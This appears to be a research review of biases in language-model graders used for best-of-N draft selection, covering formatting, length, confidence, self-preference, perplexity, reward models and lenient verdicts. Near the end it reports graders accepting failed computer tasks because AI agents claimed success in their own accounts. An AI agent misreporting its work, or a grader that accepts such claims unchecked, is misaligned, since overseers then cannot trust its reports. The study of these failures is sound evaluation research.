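Soumik also gave the graders the same content twice, once as plain prose and once in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, while every grader except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of them. The human figure is only a rough guide, because one of the two people was Soumik and the two agreed barely more often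 than chance.

The preference for markdown was much weaker for creative writing. It fell to zero for Claude, and GPT-4o leaned towards plain prose (−0.45), though each figure rests on only ten questions. Formatting is probably a minor concern when comparing versions of a paragraph, but a bigger one when comparing explanatory articles. A prompt that reduces one bias can also increase another. Asking for step-by-step analysis reduced the preference for markdown in Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but increased the preference for length in Claude and GPT-4o.

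In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) covered more features with JudgeBiasBench, a set of tests for 12 biases. They started with pairs of chatbot answers in which people had already chosen the better one. For each stylistic feature, a model added the feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. For five of the features, the table shows the percentage of each grader's originally correct verdicts that became wrong. The last two rows are reward models.

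| Grader | Length | Formatting | Assertive tone | Specific detail | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 45.5 | 28.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 21.4 | 50.2 | 28.1 | 26.8 | 12.4 |

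Length and formatting misled these graders most often. Specific detail, meaning figures and technical terms that make an answer look precise, misled GPT-3.5 Turbo almost half the time but Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever. Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to grade, still reversed 68.4% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer sounded more assertive.

Some reversals happen by chance, because a grader can change its verdict on a close pair for no particular reason. Across all 12 biases, the alterations turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts right. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the numbers were 1,087 and 118. So the altered features explain most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors and a much smaller part of Claude's.

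Another detail of the design may make the benchmark underestimate how easily surface features mislead strong graders. Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked the better answer. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had accidentally spoiled that answer, but it also removed any pair that fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Graders' preferences can change quickly, as they have for citations. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, adding a made-up reference to an answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose that answer more often, by 12 points if it was the worse answer and 6 if it was the better one. Every 2026 grader chose such answers less often, by 14 to 36 points for the worse answer and 32 to 39 for the better one. Some of the references were implausible, such as a remark about a bird leaving its nest that GPT-4-Turbo attributed to Nelson Mandela. The graders may be right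 to distrust them, and the result is weak evidence of how graders treat real sources.

### One sentence, three ways

A short example shows how these preferences might affect a choice between drafts. Suppose the original is plain:

- "The council closed the bridge in March because two of its cables had rusted through."

A writer model might pad it:

- "In March, the council made the decision to close the bridge, which meant that nobody could cross it, and the reason for this closure was that two of its cables had rusted through."

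Or it might make it ornate:

- "In March the bridge fell silent, its cables weeping rust into the dark arithmetic of the river."

The padded sentence benefits from verbosity bias. Judging by the experiments above, it is most likely to win with a grader such as Llama 3.3 70B or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and would probably lose with the 2026 models. The ornate sentence benefits from the preference for literary-sounding words that Heilig found, especially if the grader is prompted to judge literary quality. It also omits the council and the reason for the closure, which a grader can't detect without the original.

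One measured bias in graders, a preference for confidence, favors the plain sentence. A grader would probably score "The council closed the bridge because of rust" higher than "The council appears to have closed the bridge, possibly because of rust", even if the writer wasn't sure about the cause.

### Does it matter whether the grader sees one text or two?

Scoring texts one at a time doesn't remove these biases. The six graders of the ICLR papers never saw two versions side by side and still favoured the confident one. These experiments can't show directly whether single scoring or pairwise comparison makes the biases worse, because none of them gave the same grader the same altered texts both ways. In JudgeBiasBench, formatting reversed 12% to 42% of correct verdicts by general-purpose models, which compared pairs, and 20% to 50% by reward models, which scored each answer alone. The reward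 models also differ in size and training, so the scoring method may not explain the difference.

Pairwise comparison may magnify small preferences. GPT-5.5 gave the confident and cautious versions the same score for 72% of the papers. If it had to pick one, a slight bias toward confidence could decide many of those ties.

Lukassen and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight graders that return a probability for each answer instead of writing out a verdict. In most of their tests, an irrelevant cue reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone and citations on the better answer were exceptions that reversed even confident verdicts. The choice between drafts of one paragraph is usually close too, so surface features are more likely to decide it.

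A grader's scores also vary when it reviews the same text more than once. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had graders review the same paper ten times, a typical grader's scores varied by about half a point, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 1.24. The confident versions scored between 0.1 and 0.8 points higher on average. That bias is clear across 504 papers, but someone comparing a single pair of scores couldn't distinguish it from ordinary variation.

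Single scoring avoids order effects, though Lukassen and colleagues found these much smaller in newer models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, swapping the order of two answers changed 37 more verdicts per hundred than repeating the same prompt did. The figure was 21 for GPT-4o and at most 6 for the 2026 models that write out their verdicts. Some graders that return only probabilities were much more sensitive to order, at up to 24, so running each comparison in both orders is still worthwhile with them.

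## Why do graders have this taste?

The features that raise a grader's score differ between graders, and some have changed since 2023. The cause matters to anyone choosing a grader. If graders favour text that they recognise as their own, a writer can avoid the problem by using another company's model as the grader. If graders learned their taste from the ratings of similar people, switching companies won't help much.

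Most of the research concerns four explanations. More than one can be true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What the grader does | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Scores predictable text higher, whoever wrote it | Equally predictable texts get similar scores, even if the grader wrote one of them |
| Self-recognition | Favours text it can identify as its own | Graders from different companies favour different texts |
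| Inherited preferences | Repeats the preferences of the people whose choices trained it | Graders share a taste, and human raters show it too |
| Surface reading | Credits signs of quality without checking the content | Text with the right signs and no meaning scores well |

### Familiarity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how well it predicted the tokens that actually came. For a text of N tokens:

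perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token, given the tokens before it) )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. The formula gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing each token from four equally likely options. If the last token is replaced with a more surprising one, with a probability of 1/128, the perplexity doubles to 8. Models write by picking probable tokens, so a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

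Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that this explains self-preference. They used 33,000 chatbot conversations in which people had compared two answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

To find out why graders favour their own text, Wataoka and colleagues examined six open models whose token probabilities they could read. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, four were also about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own. The researchers concluded that graders favour familiar text, and that their own text is one example of it. But they couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the grader with the strongest self-preference,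 so they never tested the explanation on it.

Tutone and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama 3.3 70B. A story's perplexity correlated negatively with all 11 of the grader's scores, so more predictable stories tended to score higher. The correlation was moderate even for originality and novelty, where one might expect unpredictable writing to do well.

Their readers also slightly preferred predictable stories, with perplexity correlating at −0.23 with effectiveness and −0.21 with elaboration. Among the machine stories alone, the grader's scores had a very weak correlation with perplexity in the opposite direction, so the overall result may not apply to someone comparing five machine drafts. It is hard to be sure, because the grader gave most machine stories full marks and its scores therefore varied little.

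Unpredictable text is also often worse text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. One method was to raise the model's temperature, which makes it choose improbable words more often. In one of the resulting stories, a map shows a river, but according to the next line the river disappeared centuries ago, and a character then asks why it is missing from the map. The two researchers read eight pairs blind and preferred the more predictable story in six. A grader that prefers the more predictable stories might just be rejecting incoherent ones.

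Other tests suggest that perplexity explains only part of a grader's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a grader's preference and the difference in perplexity. Squared, those correlations mean that perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at outputs that were all highly predictable to the grader. Self-preference remained clear on a coding test, at 1.48 on a scale where 1 means none, but nearly disappeared on a health test, at 1.03.

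### Self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries of news articles from those written by people and two other models 73.5% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well they recognised their own summaries, and found that the models preferred their own summaries more when they were better at recognising them.

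They also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as theirs. On the other set, the swap made no clear difference.

Recognition is hard to separate from a judgement of quality, because models tend to claim good text as their own. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two responses they had written and, in a separate prompt, which was better. Models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more often, and recognition accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in preference, depending on the kind of text. When the other response came from a much stronger model, many models did worse than chance at recognising their own.

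St. Amand and colleagues also showed that changing which text a model identifies as its own can change which text it prefers. They trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify text by another model, Qwen 3.0 30B, as its own. When GPT-OSS 20B then ranked several models' answers, it put Qwen's an average of 1.14 places higher than it had before the training. The reverse experiment, with Qwen as the grader, had a smaller effect of 0.33 places.

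There is less evidence that this happens without special training. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did. If recognition were the cause, telling the graders who wrote each answer should have strengthened this preference, but it slightly weakened it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for text quality and how harshly each grader scored. Labels saying who wrote a text did affect the scores, but people comparing drafts rarely attach them.

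A preference for machine-written text, shared by all graders, seems to matter much more than each grader's preference for its own text. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, then chose between machine and human descriptions. For products, the five models chose GPT-4's text over the human text 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time.

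*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the results to see whether each model favoured its own text more than the other models favoured it. The extra preference averaged 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance, and the data make a true average above about 4 points unlikely. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the answer, as the head of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the analysis uses public data. The five models date from 2024 or earlier.

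Graders may share a taste because developers have trained many models on ChatGPT's output. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that this training spread ChatGPT's style to models from other companies. If it also spread the taste, replacing a GPT grader with another company's model would remove only a small part of the problem. Switching may still be worthwhile, because other studies that Żatuchin reviews found that graders favoured related models by 3 to 12 points.

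A model can be right to prefer its own answer, because a good model's answer may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tasks with answers that a program could check. On maths problems where only one of two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Prose has no answer key, so a model's preference for its own style is harder to justify. According to Żatuchin, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, which suggests that much of it is a preference for style.

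### Preferences inherited from human raters

Developers turn a raw language model into a chat assistant partly by asking people which of two answers is better. They train a reward model on these choices, then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A small bias in these people's choices can therefore pass into both reward models and the chat models that people use as graders.

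Reward models commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns scores into chances of winning. If texts A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), then:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. Suppose, as an illustration, that raters add 0.3 to a text's score for every extra 100 words. If two texts are equally good but one is 200 words longer, the longer one scores 0.6 higher and wins about 65% of the time.

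Training adjusts the reward model's scores until they match the raters' choices. The data doesn't mark the longer text's extra wins as mistakes, so even a perfectly trained reward model learns to add 0.6 to that text's score. Collecting more choices from the same raters only makes the model's estimate of their bias more precise.

Selection then makes the bias stronger. The raters chose the longer text 65% of the time, but a system that keeps the draft with the highest reward model score will choose it every time. It would do so even if the shorter text were better by 0.5, a gap large enough that unbiased raters would prefer the shorter text 62% of the time.

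Real preference data contains this kind of bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that the answers people chose were generally longer than those they rejected. Ten widely used reward models also gave the highest scores to detailed versions of GPT-4's answers and the lowest to concise ones. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a developers' account of training a chat model, reports that raters favoured longer, well-structured answers. The developers tried to correct for this by grouping answer pairs by difference in length and balancing the groups.

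In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length. The resulting models still achieved most of the improvement that training on human preferences had produced.

The preference for length is partly reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want thorough answers, which tend to be long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two corrections for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on questions where people wanted the longer answer. But someone who wants a thorough answer to a question doesn't necessarily want a longer paragraph in an essay.

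Raters also seem to prefer typical text. *Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), calls this "typicality bias" and attributes it to a general human liking for the familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that, even when two answers are equally correct, raters tend to favour the one to which a base model (one without chat training) assigns a higher probability. As with length, a perfectly trained reward model would learn this preference too. A link between low perplexity and high scores could therefore come partly from human raters, so familiarity and inheritance are hard to separate as explanations.

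### Can a grader notice the register it was trained on?

In a footnote to *On Slop*, Kirchner suggested that his grader chose the sloppier paragraph because its training had included the same chatbot style it was meant to catch. The grader might therefore treat that style as good writing and fail to detect it.

Models can notice machine prose, so Kirchner's comparison doesn't hold literally. Human summaries were the easiest for all three models that Panickssery and colleagues tested to tell from their own. Haverals and Martin's graders scored text lower when it was labeled as machine-written, so they could also treat machine authorship as a fault. The more plausible version of Kirchner's idea is that a grader can detect the style of machine prose but counts it as a sign of quality unless told otherwise.

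Nik Khah and Bahreini came close to testing whether chat training teaches a model to favor its own register. They compared versions of two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from before, during and after chat training. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories written by the other family. If chat training does have this effect, the later versions should prefer predictable stories more strongly.

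Chat training changed the models' writing much more than their judgement. The trained versions' stories were less surprising per token, by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr, as measured by a model from the other family. But when the researchers asked the models which story was better, the estimated preference for predictable stories grew by less than one percentage point in every trained version, though the data can't rule out growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2 already slightly preferred predictable stories before any chat training.

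This counts against Kirchner's explanation but doesn't refute it. The models have only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading graders. Predictability is also only one part of a register, and the stories in every pair came from different stages of training, so the researchers couldn't separate a taste for predictable writing from a taste for other features of the later models' prose.

### Surface reading

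A grader that scores only surface features rewards detail, rare words or a confident tone whether or not they add anything. Tutone and colleagues' grader fits this description, because its creativity scores mainly tracked elaboration.

Nik Khah and Bahreini found a more extreme case when they had their graders compare a story with the same words in random order. Asked which was "more creative", both untrained models usually chose the real story, but none of the trained versions did so reliably. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The researchers think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". Asked which was "better", every version chose the real story at least 88% of the time, but none reliably detected when a story had been written for a different prompt.

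Familiarity can't explain the choice of scrambled words, because random word order is very hard to predict. It also doesn't easily explain Heilig's experiment, in which models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 gave high marks to literary-sounding nonsense. Nobody reported the perplexity of those sentences, but phrases like "eschaton pooling in existential void" are unlikely to be more predictable than a sentence about a man walking down a street in the rain. The high marks would make sense if the models rewarded rare, literary words regardless of meaning.

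Newer graders don't read everything this way, however. The 2026 models in Lukassen and colleagues' tests penalised padding and made-up references in maths and science answers. Unlike those answers, a story contains nothing definite to check, and a grader asked to judge its literary quality may rely on signs of literary effort.

### Which explanations hold for current models?

Surface reading is the explanation with the most direct evidence for the newest graders, but that evidence covers only literary prose. Heilig tested one company's models on deliberately extreme text, so the test can't show how often the same thing happens with ordinary drafts.

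The inherited preference for length is well documented in human choices and in reward models from 2023 and 2024. It no longer predicts how the 2026 prompted graders judge padding, perhaps because developers have corrected for it. A typicality bias, which is a preference for familiar phrasing, could survive those corrections because balancing the length of answers doesn't remove it. No one has yet traced this bias from raters' choices to a current grader's judgments of prose.

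The evidence for familiarity comes mostly from older or smaller open models, because outsiders usually can't compute perplexity for the leading commercial ones. Self-preference still appears in studies from 2026, but its size varies with the task and the method. Żatuchin cites one study of 20 graders in which eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down. Self-preference therefore doesn't explain well why graders from several companies share a preference.

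## Why can a grader that is usually wrong not simply be reversed?

Kirchner preferred the human text in 90% of his comparisons, and his grader preferred it in 5%. The obvious response is to do the opposite of whatever the grader recommends, which doesn't require knowing why it prefers the wrong text.

Reversing the grader would work on the pairs Kirchner measured. The reversed grader would pick the human text 95% of the time and agree with him on 85% to 95% of pairs, whereas the original agreed with him on 5% to 15%. The exact figure depends on which text he preferred in the 5% of pairs where the reversed grader would pick the machine text. Agreement would be 95% if he preferred the machine text in all of those pairs, and 85% if he preferred the human text in all of them.

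However, a rule of always keeping the human text, with no grader, would agree with him on 90% of the same pairs. The reversed grader may do little more than tell human prose from machine prose, which doesn't help in best-of-N selection, where a machine wrote every draft. The 5% figure doesn't measure how the grader ranks those drafts against each other, and the grader may not rank them at all. In Tutone and colleagues' study, the grader gave every machine story full marks for creativity, so reversing its scores would leave them tied.

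### The highest and the lowest of N scores

Suppose the grader does give the drafts different scores. Let F(x) be the chance that a single draft scores x or less, and assume that the drafts are independent. The highest of N scores is x or less only if all N of them are:

chance that the highest score is at most x = F(x)^N

The lowest score is above x only if all N scores are above x, which has a chance of (1 − F(x))^N. Therefore:

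chance that the lowest score is at most x = 1 − (1 − F(x))^N

If the scores are symmetric around some middle value m, these two mirror each other. Symmetry means that F(m − t) = 1 − F(m + t) for any distance t. Putting m − t into the second formula gives:

1 − (1 − F(m − t))^N = 1 − F(m + t)^N

The left side is the chance that the lowest score is at least t below the middle, and the right side is the chance that the highest is more than t above it. Skewed scores break the symmetry. If most drafts score about 8 and a few score 3, the best of five will be an ordinary draft that scores about 8, while the worst may well be one of the 3s.

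Kirchner gave this asymmetry as his reason for not reversing the grader, but it is only part of the explanation, because selection depends on the order of the scores, not their size. For example, squaring a set of positive scores changes the shape of F but not which draft is chosen. If a grader ranked the drafts in exactly the wrong order, reversing it would still pick the best one, however skewed the scores were. Skew in the quality of the drafts would only limit the benefit. If some drafts are terrible and none are outstanding, choosing the best draft gains less than choosing the worst one loses.

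For reversal to pick bad text, the grader has to be wrong about the good drafts and right about the bad ones. To see why, let q(u) be the average quality of drafts at position u in the grader's ranking, where 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top. The average quality of the chosen draft is then:

- taking the highest score: the integral from 0 to 1 of q(u) × N × u^(N−1)
- taking the lowest score: the integral from 0 to 1 of q(u) × N × (1 − u)^(N−1)

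With five drafts, the highest-scoring one comes from the top fifth of the grader's scores 67% of the time and from the bottom half 3% of the time. The lowest-scoring one comes from the bottom fifth 67% of the time and from the top half 3% of the time. Reversed selection therefore depends mostly on how the grader ranks low-scoring drafts, which hardly affects ordinary selection.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same asymmetry when a score is used to train a model. The paper compared a score that ranks the best answers backwards with one that ranks the worst answers backwards. Under heavy training, errors about the best answers made the results collapse. When the score ranked just the top 10% correctly, training came close to the ideal result even though the score misjudged everything else. Reversing a grader gives the highest scores to the drafts it had scored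 lowest. If the grader was right that those drafts were the worst, the reversed version is wrong about the top of its ranking, where errors do the most damage.

### Five drafts, three kinds

Suppose a writer model produces plain drafts 45% of the time, ornate drafts 45% of the time and broken drafts 10% of the time. A broken draft might contradict itself or stop mid-sentence. Readers like the plain drafts best, but the grader ranks ornate above plain and plain above broken.

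With five drafts, the grader's top choice is plain only if none of the five is ornate and at least one is plain. The chance of that is 0.55^5 − 0.10^5, or about 5%. The grader picks an ornate draft about 95% of the time.

If the writer reverses the grader and takes its lowest-ranked draft, that draft is broken whenever at least one of the five is, which happens 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). It is ornate only if all five are (2%), and plain in the remaining 57% of cases. That is better than the 5% chance of a plain draft from taking the top-ranked one, and better than the 45% from picking blindly, but about two times in five the writer gets a text that no one would want.

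The writer can still use the same grader to discard broken drafts, because it reliably ranks them last. If a separate test discards the ornate drafts, only plain ones remain. The writer then gets a plain draft whenever at least one of the five is plain, which has a probability of 1 − 0.55^5, or 95%.

| Number of drafts | Highest-ranked is plain | Lowest-ranked is plain | Lowest-ranked is broken | Plain draft survives both tests |
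|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 29% | 61% | 19% | 70% |
| 3 | 17% | 64% | 27% | 83% |
| 5 | 5% | 57% | 41% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 35% | 65% | 99.7% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 12% | 88% | over 99.9% |

The reversed grader does best when it chooses among three drafts and gets steadily worse as the number grows. A test on pairs would not show this. When two drafts are of different kinds, the reversed grader is right 69% of the time (assuming that readers prefer an ornate draft to a broken one), because most such pairs contain a plain draft and an ornate one. Someone who measured that 69% and then used the reversed grader to choose among 20 drafts would get a broken one almost every time.

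Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) describe the general pattern in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They studied problems with definite right answers, where best-of-N selection succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one draft to two helps if a correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one. With many drafts, only the highest scores matter, and if the incorrect answers' scores are more spread out, an incorrect answer eventually gets the highest score.

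For bell-curve scores, they estimate the number of drafts at which the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one:

n* = exp( (difference in average score)² / (2 × (difference in spread)²) )

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones. The scorer is then right on about 71% of pairs, but the formula gives an n* of about 7. The formula is an approximation that works best for large numbers of drafts, so 7 indicates the rough scale rather than the ideal number.

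Reversing the grader in the example creates this situation. It sends most of the unwanted drafts (the ornate ones) to the bottom of the ranking and a few (the broken ones) to the top. On average, the unwanted drafts rank lower than the plain drafts, but their ranks are far more spread out.

### Graders notice faults more easily than merits

The example assumes that graders recognise bad drafts but misjudge good ones. Several studies suggest that real graders do something similar, although more often they can't tell good drafts apart.

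The most relevant study for prose is *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and the M-A-P group. The researchers collected 1,800 pairs of machine-written texts in English and Chinese, across eight genres from fiction to advertising copy. They removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or obvious departures from the prompt, and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators had scored the remaining texts for creativity, style and emotional effect, and a pair counted only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text. Fourteen prompted graders picked that text 53.9% of the time on average, and four conventional reward models picked it 52.7% of the time. The researchers note that reward models score about 95% on a standard test made up largely of factual errors, safety violations and failures to follow instructions.

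Reversing a grader that is right 53.9% of the time produces one that is right 46.1% of the time. Both are close to chance, so the ranking contains little information in either direction. The results also varied by genre. Nvidia's AceMath-7B, one of the reward models, was right on 18.2% of the Chinese poetry pairs and 61.5% of the Chinese role-play pairs, so reversing it would have helped with the poems and hurt with the role-play. Even the poetry result may be a fluke, since two right answers out of eleven would give 18.2%.

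However, one reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, was right on 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese ones. It writes out its reasoning before choosing, but two related models that do the same scored between 50% and 63%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain its accuracy.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found the same weakness with chat answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and in 99% of cases at least two answers shared the top score. Choosing the highest-scoring answer captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. Two of the four answers came from the same model with the same instructions, which probably added to the ties. GPT-5 was nearly perfectly accurate, however, when Landesberg paired an ordinary answer with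 one from a model set up to be unhelpful. Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly recovered much of the information lost in the scores, so some of the ties came from coarse scoring rather than an inability to tell the answers apart.

In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics for 1,000 prompts, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini used them to score pairs of answers. The scores matched GPT-4.1's own preferences for 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Although 40.3% is below half, reversing the scores would not necessarily improve agreement, because the experiment counted ties as errors and a tie stays a tie when reversed. The experiment also measured agreement with another model's preferences, not a reader's.

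Reward models rarely produce ties, and their fine distinctions can be meaningless. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got a slightly higher score than Farah, −18.8. The model mostly separated right answers from wrong ones, but it also ranked the right answers by something other than correctness, perhaps fame.

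Their remedy is to replace the continuous score with a few levels, such as pass and fail. They prove that if the irrelevant part of a score is small compared with the gap between good and bad answers, a well-placed threshold keeps the useful distinction and removes the false ones. Farah and Sock show that real scores don't always meet that condition. Even when they do, someone still has to find the right threshold.

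Graders are also better at finding gross faults than partial ones. In an earlier paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models mark answers to trivia questions against a list of correct answers. GPT-4 caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of the underspecified ones, such as a list of Tudor monarchs with "Edward" for Edward VI. A paragraph that is nearly right is more like an underspecified answer than a wrong one.

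### What an acceptance is worth, and what a rejection is worth

If a grader is mainly useful for finding faults, it is natural to use it to check whether a draft is acceptable. But graders tend to accept drafts, so their verdicts need careful interpretation.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in *Beyond Consensus*. They had language models write feedback on the mistakes in 366 Python programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled each comment from six of those models as valid or invalid, and fourteen models then judged the same comments. Most accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught under 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a grader could accept nearly everything and still look accurate overall.

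Suppose instead that half of the outputs are valid, and that the grader accepts 96% of valid outputs and rejects 25% of invalid ones. Out of 100 valid and 100 invalid outputs, it accepts 96 valid and 75 invalid ones. An accepted output is therefore valid 56% of the time, hardly better than the 50% without the grader. It rejects 4 valid and 25 invalid outputs, so a rejected output is invalid 86% of the time. Reversing the grader would mean keeping the 29 rejected outputs, of which only 4 are valid.

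Thakur and colleagues call this habit leniency bias and estimated it with a simple statistical model. In that model, a grader gives the right verdict some of the time and otherwise calls the answer correct with a certain probability, which would be 0.5 for an unbiased guesser. They estimated this probability at 0.69 for GPT-4, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B. JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained for grading, was strict, at 0.19.

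Newer graders are still mostly lenient, but the best are much less so. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on a computer, such as editing a file or using a website. The models judged whether the agent had finished the task. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all 27 models, and by about two to one among the strongest. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate, was nearly balanced between the two errors, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards strictness.

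The table applies the same half-valid assumption to some of these graders. "Hard" refers to a set of 284 recordings, and the human annotators disagreed on most of them.

| Grader and task | Accepts valid outputs | Catches invalid outputs | An accepted output is valid | A rejected output is invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical grader, code feedback | 96% | 25% | 56% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code feedback | 84% | 54% | 64% | 77% |
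| GPT-4o, hard computer tasks | 91% | 17% | 52% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all computer tasks | 91% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, hard computer tasks | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A rejection is trustworthy when the grader rejects bad outputs much more often than good ones, as in the first row. Leniency alone isn't enough. GPT-4o accepted most of the hard recordings, good or bad, and its rare rejections were right only 65% of the time. For a balanced grader like Claude Opus 4.8, acceptances and rejections are about equally trustworthy.

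A rejection is also more likely to be right when more of the outputs are bad, so a veto is most useful when the writer model often fails. At Jain and colleagues' actual rate of 7.5% invalid comments, only 34% of the typical grader's rejections would be right, because there are so many valid comments for it to reject by mistake.

Sun and colleagues also investigated why the graders accepted failed work. Each recording included screenshots and the agent's own running account of its work. Changing which screenshots the grader saw reversed 5% to 7% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same grader with some randomness. Removing the agent's account reversed 22.7%. The graders had relied more on what the agent wrote than on what the screen showed, so they often accepted failed work when the agent reported success. A grader of prose has no screenshots to check a paragraph against, and if it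 judges in the same way, it will tend to accept a paragraph that reads like a confident, finished argument.

### Letting a minority reject

A panel of lenient graders stays lenient under majority voting, because the graders that miss a fault outvote the few that notice it. In Jain and colleagues' test, a majority vote of the 14 graders caught only 19.2% of invalid comments. They proposed a "minority veto" instead, in which the panel rejects a comment if at least a set number of graders call it invalid. With that number set at four, the panel caught 30.9% of invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones.

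That is a modest improvement. If half of the outputs were valid, an accepted output would be valid 58% of the time at those rates. Jain and colleagues chose four as the threshold because, compared with human labels, it gave the smallest error in estimating what share of a model's comments were valid. A writer choosing between drafts has a different purpose, and can throw good drafts away as long as one is left.

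Their data allow a rough estimate of what a harsher rule would do. The 14 graders unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid comments and 26% of the invalid ones. If a single objection were enough to reject a comment, the panel would lose about 42% of the valid comments and catch about 74% of the invalid ones. With half of the comments valid, 69% of the accepted ones would be valid. No voting rule could catch the remaining 26% of invalid comments, because no grader objected to them.

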